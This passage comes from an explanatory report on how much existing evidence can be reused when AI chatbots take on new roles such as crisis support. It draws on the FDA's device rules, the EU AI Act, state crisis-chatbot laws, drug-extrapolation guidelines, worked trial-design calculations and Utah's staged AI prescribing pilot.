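| Let it diagnose and treat depression with no clinician involved | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, a way to rule out other illnesses, extensive randomised trials, and a way to stop or get help |
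| Let it diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness | A very high standard of evidence, since members considered this the riskiest extension for adults |
| Offer it to children and adolescents | Large controlled trials in young people, continuous oversight by clinicians, and a design for each stage of development |

Members did not assume that a good result in the first role would hold in the others. They discussed requiring trials to show that a device working alone does as well as one with human involvement. The Therabot trial, in which staff monitored every message, did not make this comparison. Members also wanted stronger comparators than a waiting list, fewer exclusions, and monitoring after release to catch any shift away from the intended use.

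The committee judged that AI systems couldn't reliably assess severity, rule out other conditions or detect suicidality, but this judgement may soon be out of date. The best model on DistressBench has since recognised crises well, though only in simulated conversations. Better models could pass these trials more easily, but the trials would still be needed.

#### Whether a wellness claim should be enough

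Speakers at the meeting disagreed about the distinction between wellness products and medical devices. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a chatbot for stress and relationship problems, argued that such products can remain low-risk under the existing rules. He said Ash repeatedly tells users it can't diagnose them. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research organisation, replied in effect that the distinction is unreliable, because a vulnerable user can quickly go from a mild problem to a crisis.

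Hull has a point that a company promising only to help with stress hasn't claimed to have evidence that it can treat depression, and full medical trials for every relaxation app would be excessive. But Zuckerman's objection is about what users do, and a modest claim doesn't stop a user from mentioning suicide. Reminders may not help either. Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that they can't overcome people's tendency to trust automated advice, so regulators may need to limit what the systems are allowed to do.

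The FDA hasn't resolved how to assess generative AI devices before and after release. In August, it announced a discussion paper on the devices and invited comments on this question (FDA, 2026). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent hundreds of comments.

### Off-label prescribing

The FDA controls what a company may claim about a drug more tightly than how doctors use it. Doctors can legally prescribe an approved drug for a condition or age group, or at a dose, that the FDA hasn't approved. This *off-label* use is one of the few kinds of reuse common enough for researchers to measure the harm.

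Eguale and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population*, followed 46,021 adults in Quebec whose doctors recorded the reason for each new prescription. Patients taking a drug for an approved use had 12.5 adverse events per 10,000 person-months, compared with 19.7 for off-label use. A person-month is one person taking a drug for one month.

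The researchers then separated off-label uses by the strength of the evidence for them. The rate for uses without strong evidence was 21.7. After adjustment for differences between patients, their risk was 1.54 times that of approved uses (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 1.72). The risk for off-label uses with strong evidence was 1.10 times that of approved uses, with an interval of 0.88 to 1.38, which is consistent with no difference.

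So regulatory approval of a use seems to matter less than good evidence for it. The study can't prove this, because doctors may try untested uses on patients who are sicker or have run out of other options, and adjustment may not remove the whole difference. It also measured only harm, so some patients who had adverse events may still have been better off with the drug.

Moving an AI system to an untested role could well be riskier than prescribing a drug off-label. A drug's composition stays the same when a doctor prescribes it for something else, while a supplier may update a chatbot at any time. A patient taking a drug off-label also has a doctor who chose it and can stop it, but someone confiding in a general-purpose chatbot often has no comparable supervision.

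### Changes of purpose under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act also starts from the use stated by a system's *provider*, usually the company that developed it. It defines the system's *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 3*). A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system.

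The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex I of the Act covers products, such as medical devices, whose existing safety laws require an outside assessment. Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

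A later change may require a new assessment if it is a *substantial modification*. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. The provider can therefore avoid some reassessments by planning updates in advance. The FDA has a similar system, the predetermined change control plan.

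CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank paper, cites the European Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a new assessment of a modified product needn't repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect. This principle is sensible, but it works only if someone can tell which aspects those are.

CERRE gives examples of how hard it can be to tell whether a change is a substantial modification. In one, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds analysis of video recordings. Together these changes are probably a substantial modification. If the retailer instead uses the unchanged system for applicants to all its jobs, including senior ones, it is unclear whether that is a substantial modification, although the evidence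 from entry-level applicants may have little relevance to senior managers.

Suppose a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second to detect deterioration afterwards. The second system sets its alarm thresholds partly from the first system's scores. The first system's supplier improves its model for elderly patients, as planned in its original assessment, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the second system may miss more patients even though nobody has changed it. Assessing each system separately would not reveal this risk.

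#### Who becomes responsible

Under Article 25, a company becomes the legal provider of someone else's AI system, with all of a provider's duties, if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The same happens if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on one.

A new purpose can make a company the provider of a high-risk system even if the software doesn't change. In one of CERRE's examples, this happens to a company that licenses a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants from their CVs. This closely matches the idea that a new role needs its own evidence, and it puts the duty to provide that evidence on whoever chose the role.

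The rule works less well when nobody clearly makes that choice. Suppose a company gives all its staff a general-purpose chatbot, and people in the personnel department use it first to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates. CERRE considers it unclear whether this makes the company a provider. A strict answer would make many ordinary employers providers, while a lenient one would allow gradual role creep. An agent could even take on a high-risk task by itself, without anyone having deployed it to do so.

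#### What the first provider must hand over

A company that becomes a provider needs evidence, and much of it belongs to the original developer. The EU amended Article 25 in July 2026 to specify what the developer has to share. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient for assessing compliance
- information about known limitations and ways in which the system fails
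- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

This is close to what someone reusing evidence would want, and the known failures are especially valuable.

But the developer owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exemption is fair to a small company that makes a harmless tool and doesn't want to support uses it never chose. It also gives every developer a reason to add a sentence to its terms ruling out such changes and then withhold its test results. A company that converts the system anyway would have a provider's duties but no right under this rule to the evidence it needs. A separate paragraph requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on what information they will provide, which may help if the supplier is willing to deal with the new provider.

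It isn't obvious how clear the sentence has to be. OpenAI's model card for Whisper recommends against using the model in high-risk domains, but that may not count as specifying that nobody is to change the system into a high-risk one.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The main reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements until their design changes significantly. But software can become dangerous in a new role with almost no change to its design, as Ariane 5 showed.

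The Act might also not cover a chatbot that replaces a helpline. The chatbot could be high-risk as a medical device if its provider intended it to treat an illness, or it could fall under Annex III if it sorted emergency patients by urgency. A chatbot that offers only information and comfort might be in neither group, even if many of its users were suicidal.

### State laws on crisis conversations

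Some American states regulate what a chatbot must do in a crisis, whatever its maker claims it is for. Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) notes that several states, including Illinois, had acted on AI in mental health by September 2025. The Illinois law bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, so it still applies only to services that count as therapy.

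California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, depends much less on how the maker describes the product. It covers "companion chatbots", which it defines largely by what they can do, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations. An operator may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The operator must publish the protocol, which must include referring people who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Calling the product entertainment or a wellness aid doesn't remove these duties. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, but this exemption depends on how people use the chatbot.

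New York has required a similar protocol since November 2025. Its law applies to AI companions *designed* to simulate a human relationship, which leaves more room to argue about what the developer intended.

These laws cover conversations that a wellness claim leaves unregulated, but they require a procedure without requiring evidence that it works. Outside testers found that ChatGPT Health's built-in crisis messages appeared inconsistently. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but that count won't show how many crises a chatbot missed. Suppose two companies each report 9,000 referrals, all for real crises. If the first company's users had 10,000 crises and the second's had 30,000, the first chatbot missed 10% of them and the second missed 70%. To find the missed crises, someone would have to check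 the conversations where the chatbot made no referral.

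## Deciding what to reuse and what to test again

Even where the law requires evidence for a new use, someone has to work out how much of the old evidence still counts. One reason to doubt that this is worth attempting is a problem the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To show that a prevention trial is relevant to people in crisis, researchers would need to know how people in crisis respond to the chatbot, but a study that established this would make the prevention trial unnecessary.

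### The extrapolator's circle

In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott recounts Steel's main example, which concerns aflatoxins, poisons that come from mould. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. Nobody could ethically give people the poison to find out whether humans respond like rats or like mice.

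Researchers compared only the stages at which the species were likely to differ, especially how the body breaks the poison down, instead of tracing the whole process in humans. The first phase of breakdown was similar in mice, rats and humans. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not, so the rat was the better model. Steel calls this method *comparative process tracing*. It works best when every effect has to pass through one late stage, because a similar result at that stage means any earlier differences didn't matter.

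A simpler policy is to assume that a result carries over unless someone knows a reason it wouldn't. Trott explains that this policy makes reuse easiest to justify when people know least about the new role.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, objects that Steel's method is much less useful for predicting the effect of something new. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed to the poison, so researchers had data on the outcomes. Khosrowi contrasts this with a plan to give out insecticide-treated bed nets, which reduce malaria only if people hang them up, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Before anyone in a new region has a net, ordinary survey data can't show what people there would do with one. Researchers could find out by handing out nets, but extrapolation is supposed to make that experiment unnecessary.

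Khosrowi's partial remedy is to test pieces of the process. Researchers can try the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents how they would use a net. Residents may guess wrong or give the answer that gets them a free net, so researchers need to check their answers against other sources.

This is easier for a chatbot than for a poison or a bed net, because developers can run it on messages from the new role without exposing anyone to its replies. In a crisis conversation, the person has to reveal the danger, the chatbot has to recognise it and offer suitable help, and the person has to accept that help. Old helpline messages are enough to test whether the chatbot recognises the danger and offers suitable help. But developers can learn what people reveal and accept only by studying real people, since simulated patients failed to predict real users' difficulties. Steel's reply to the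 circle therefore works in part, because a new study is still needed but can be much smaller.

Khosrowi also points out that reweighting a trial's participants works only if each characteristic has the same influence in both populations. Extra teaching might help pupils in one school but hurt those in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs it. Similarly, asking a woman to set a small eating goal could help her if she is at risk of an eating disorder, but encourage her to eat less if she already has one.

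### A chain of claims for each use

Educational testing has a similar problem, since a school can use the same exam score to grade pupils, place them in classes or judge their teachers. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as an argument about a particular use. Whoever proposes the use states the claims it depends on, then evaluates them. Kane groups these claims into scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

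Suppose a chatbot recognises the danger in 180 of 200 written crisis messages, and a helpline's director wants to let it answer alone at night. The director's argument would need these claims:

1. *Scoring.* The markers were right that it recognised the danger in 180 messages.
2. *Generalisation.* It would recognise about 90% of other messages written in the same way.
3. *Extrapolation.* It would recognise about 90% of real crises on the helpline.
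4. *Decision.* Letting it answer alone would do more good than harm.

A developer who just wants to know which of two versions did better on this kind of message needs only the first two claims, but the director needs all four. Even very careful marking can't make up for a lack of evidence about what happens to callers.

Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects to using "validity" for two incompatible concerns: what a score means and whether people should use it for a given purpose. The distinction helps when a system changes roles, because a score can keep its meaning in the new role without being fit for the same use. For example, the Epic index ranked COVID-19 patients about as well as it had ranked general patients, but a low score wasn't a safe reason to reduce someone's care.

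### How drug regulators grade reuse

Drug regulators routinely decide how much new evidence they need for a new group of patients. Two of their guidelines come from ICH, an international body that harmonises the rules for approving medicines.

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024) covers the use of adult evidence for children. Companies should compare the disease, how the drug acts in the body, and the response to treatment in adults and children. Because similarity is a matter of degree, the guideline no longer uses the categories of full, partial and no extrapolation. Companies instead identify what remains uncertain and design a study to address it.

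Sometimes only part of the evidence is reusable. Heart failure mostly has different causes in adults and children, but one form, dilated cardiomyopathy, is similar in both, so adult results can support treating children with that form. In other cases, the outcome measure has to change. Adult trials may measure how far a patient walks in six minutes, but a child too young to walk can't take that test. The company then needs another measure, such as a biological marker that tracks the benefit in both groups.

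ICH's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), known as E5, covers using evidence from one region in another. It introduced the *bridging study*, a small new study that tests whether existing evidence holds in the new region. The comparison between regions includes biological differences, such as genes that affect how people break down a drug, and differences in medical practice, diet and the conduct of trials.

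| Similarity | New data for children (E11A) | New data for another region (E5) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence of similarity | Usually a check that the dose produces the drug levels that work in adults | Often none |
| Some important doubts | A study of a biological marker linked to the benefit | A controlled study of the drug's biological effect |
| Larger doubts | Studies of benefit, up to a randomised trial | A controlled clinical trial |

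E5 usually requires a clinical trial when medical practice differs in the new region or the type of drug is unfamiliar there, but one successful trial should normally be enough. Drugs are more likely to behave differently in a new region if people are likely to misuse them or if a small change in dose greatly changes the effect. Language models can be similarly sensitive to small changes, since changing a prompt's format can greatly change their accuracy. This is a reason to require more bridging evidence for a chatbot than for a simple calculator.

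Both guidelines treat safety separately. According to the European Medicines Agency, regulators once considered extrapolating safety generally unacceptable but now allow it to varying degrees. Some harms, however, occur only in the new group. Steroids can slow a child's growth, for example, which no adult trial could reveal. E5 suggests about 300 patients for assessing serious events that affect around 1% of people, which agrees with the rule of three.

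The comparison with drugs is limited because both guidelines mainly concern the same drug for the same disease, and a chatbot has no measurement equivalent to a drug's blood level to show that it is working as it did before. A move from prevention to crisis support changes both the problem and the people, so it belongs in the bottom row of the table.

### A procedure for reuse

These ideas can be combined into four steps:

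1. List which of the six parts of the role have changed, and note any change of setting too.
2. Write down the exact claim that each piece of evidence supports. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has a useful template, which requires the population, the task, the AI people had access to, the size of the effect, the outcome, the comparison and the length of the study.
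3. Mark each claim as *kept* if none of the changes affects it, *bounded* if it holds only within limits, or *lost* if it puts no useful limit on what will happen in the new role.
4. Choose the smallest study that could change the decision.

A result carried over to a new role can be enough even if it gives only a range of possible effects. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the same action would be justified under every possibility that the evidence leaves open. If every effect in the range is good enough, the organisation does not need a new study of that effect. If part of the range is harmful, the organisation can narrow the use or get more evidence. Mukundan and colleagues also recommend building limits on use into the software and staff procedures, because a limit that appears only in technical documents may not affect how people use the system.

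The FDA's criteria help to decide whether a use is new, while this procedure starts once someone has decided that it is.

### From prevention to crisis support

In one hypothetical case, an organisation wants to use a scripted prevention chatbot, like the one in the Tessa trial, on a crisis helpline. All six parts of the role will change if the developer also adds generated replies. The organisation keeps the tested version at first so that it can judge the old evidence fairly.

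| Existing evidence | Status for crisis support | Smallest useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| The course reduced concern about weight compared with a waiting list | Lost | A trial against trained volunteers |
| Reviewers found few errors in replies during the course | Bounded: applies only while users follow the course | Test replies to old helpline messages |
| The chatbot praised a user who typed "Don't eat" | Kept as a warning | Repeat this and similar messages |
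| The software replies within seconds | Kept, if the version and the number of users are similar | A short test at the helpline's busiest level |

The team starts with the cheapest study, in which clinicians judge the chatbot's replies to 300 messages from past emergencies, collected with permission and without names. If the chatbot misses 30 emergencies, the team learns that it isn't ready, and no caller has been put at risk. If it misses none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on its miss rate for messages like these. The study tests only one reply at a time, because a real caller's next message would depend on what the chatbot had said.

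A scripted course would probably fail this test. The developer would then have to build a different version, and the claims marked "kept" would need rechecking.

#### The trial

If a version passes, the next study is a randomised trial on the helpline that compares it with the trained volunteers and their usual queue. The outcome is whether the caller is safe and in contact with care seven days later. The analysis includes everyone who contacts the helpline, including people who give up waiting, because leaving them out would hide the main weakness of the volunteer service, which is the wait.

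The organisation wants to know whether the chatbot is acceptably close to the volunteers, so it needs a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest shortfall it would accept. Suppose 70% of callers reach the good outcome with volunteers and the margin is 5 percentage points. For a 90% chance of success when the two services are equally good, the number of callers in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2 \times 2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}770$$

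The chatbot passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference is above −5 points. With a result of 69%, the interval runs from about −4 to +2, so the chatbot passes. With 67%, the interval runs from about −6.1 to +0.1, so the chatbot fails, although the trial hasn't shown that it is worse than the volunteers.

With a margin of 10 points, a trial would need only about 440 callers per group, but a chatbot could pass even if it left almost 100 more callers per 1,000 without a good outcome. The European Medicines Agency allows a wider margin than usual when existing evidence makes similar efficacy likely. The prevention trial gives no reason to expect similar efficacy in a crisis, so a wider margin would be hard to defend.

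During the trial, a volunteer reads every chatbot conversation live and takes over if the chatbot misses an emergency. Each takeover counts as a failure, so the chatbot doesn't get credit for the volunteer's work. The team also fixes a *stopping rule* in advance, which pauses the trial at the fifth missed emergency among the first 100. The chance of an unnecessary pause is about 5% if the chatbot misses 2% of emergencies, and the chance of a pause rises to about 98% if it misses 10%. Any reply that encourages self-harm pauses the trial immediately.

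Deaths would also lead to a pause and a review, but they can't be the main outcome. If one caller in 5,000 died within a week, the team would expect fewer than one death in the whole trial.

A large helpline could run this trial fairly quickly. Nearly 70,000 people used NEDA's helpline in a year. At that rate, recruiting about 3,500 participants would take about 18 days if every caller agreed to take part, or about ten weeks if one in four did.

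The organisation could also choose a narrower role, such as having the chatbot only keep callers company in the queue. If 60% of callers currently wait long enough to reach a volunteer, a trial would need about 470 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. Staying in the queue is a surrogate outcome, but a reasonable one here, because a volunteer can't help someone who has left.

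### Staged release in Utah

A system can also enter a new role gradually, with people checking less of its work as its record grows. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. It first let one company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. On 5 October 2026, a pilot began in which an AI from another company, Nolla Health, issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Under the plan described in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

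Writing new prescriptions is considerably different from renewing them, because with a renewal someone has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The renewal record also comes from a different company's system, so it is hardly evidence about Nolla's. Utah's officials may have learned how to supervise such a pilot, but Nolla's AI still needs its own evidence of safety and efficacy.

The table shows how likely the physician is to see at least one serious error, if errors are independent and the physician recognises all of them.

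| True rate of serious errors | In the first 100 patients | In the first 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The first 100 patients are enough to reveal a system that often goes wrong, but they can easily miss an error that affects one patient in 100. After 500 patients without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.6%. The weekly sample is poor at catching rare errors. If the AI treated 1,000 patients a week and the physician checked 20, an error that affected one patient in 1,000 would take an average of about 50 weeks to appear in the sample. By then it would have affected about 50 people.

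These numbers are defensible for acne because Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, which limits the harm one mistake can do. The same schedule would be far too short for a crisis helpline, where an error in one of every 1,000 conversations could lead to deaths.

A physician who corrects the AI's prescriptions before patients receive them can make its record look better than it is, just as the staff who monitored Therabot could. The pilot should therefore record both what the AI proposed and what the patient received. Even careful reviewers will miss some errors, such as a wrong diagnosis that looks plausible until the treatment fails, so someone also has to follow up with the patients.

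### Local validation and the cost of delay

Youssef and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that hospitals should repeatedly test a model on their own patients instead of relying on a study from elsewhere. Mukundan and colleagues similarly think that an organisation using a system must justify its use locally, whatever evidence the developer supplies. The case for local testing is strong when the tests are easy to run, as they were for the Michigan hospital that checked the Epic index using only records it already had.

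Local validation is much less practical for rare harms. A helpline with 20 crises a day would see 300 crises in about two weeks, but a school counselling service with one a week would need almost six years to see as many. By then its supplier would have replaced the model many times. Small services would do better to share a large test of how the chatbot handles crises. Each could then test what is specific to its own service, such as whether a call at 3 a.m. reaches the person on duty.

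The 2026 guidelines for AI trials set a high standard for new studies. Their 33 recommendations include fixing the model version, measuring harms in both groups, and setting rules in advance for pausing or stopping the trial. They also recommend a stricter threshold for new causal claims, *p* < 0.005 instead of 0.05, although they allow a looser one for preregistered trials with over 1,000 people per group. The equivalent change in the helpline trial would raise the number of callers per group from about 1,770 to 2,810. Testing whether the chatbot works differently for different callers takes roughly four times as many people as testing its overall effect.

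The guidelines are this strict for good reasons. In the social and behavioural science research they cite, repeated studies typically found effects less than half as large as the originals. But nobody has tested whether following all 33 recommendations improves AI trials, and a small charity could easily conclude that it can't afford a trial. A simpler trial that measures the right outcome against the right comparator would be much better than none.

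Testing also takes time, and people may go without help in the meantime. ICH wrote E5 partly because repeating whole sets of trials in each region delayed new treatments. The case for reusing evidence is strongest where a chatbot's users would otherwise get no help, so it helps to work out when more testing is worth the delay.

Suppose 1,000 people a month contact a helpline and never get an answer. A chatbot for them would either help 5 in every 100 or harm 5 in every 100, and nobody knows which. A six-month trial would correctly show which, and the helpline would drop the chatbot if it were harmful. Without a trial, nobody would notice any harm. The table gives the expected number of people helped, minus the number harmed, over three years.

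| Policy | 5% chance that it is harmful | 30% chance that it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Release it to everyone now | 1,620 | 720 |
| Wait six months for a trial elsewhere | 1,425 | 1,050 |
| Offer it to a random half for six months, then decide | 1,560 | 1,110 |

Releasing the chatbot to everyone immediately is best only if the chance of harm is below about 8%. Between about 8% and 50%, offering it to a random half is best, because this helps some people immediately and also produces the evidence. The other half don't lose a service they already had. If the possible harm is a death and the benefit is a slightly better week, the case for immediate release is much weaker than it appears from these figures.

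This calculation applies only while the alternative is no help, and introducing the chatbot could change that. Trott recounts another of Steel's examples, an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Villagers were better off at first. But landowners then needed to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring poorer villagers, who then earned less.

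A chatbot for unanswered callers could also end up replacing volunteers if funders decide that the helpline needs fewer of them. Some people who would have reached a volunteer would then get the chatbot instead, and the trial that compared the chatbot with no help would not apply to them. The helpline should therefore keep its volunteers at least until it has compared the chatbot with them. If it lets them go before then, it loses both the comparison group and the service it would need if the chatbot failed.
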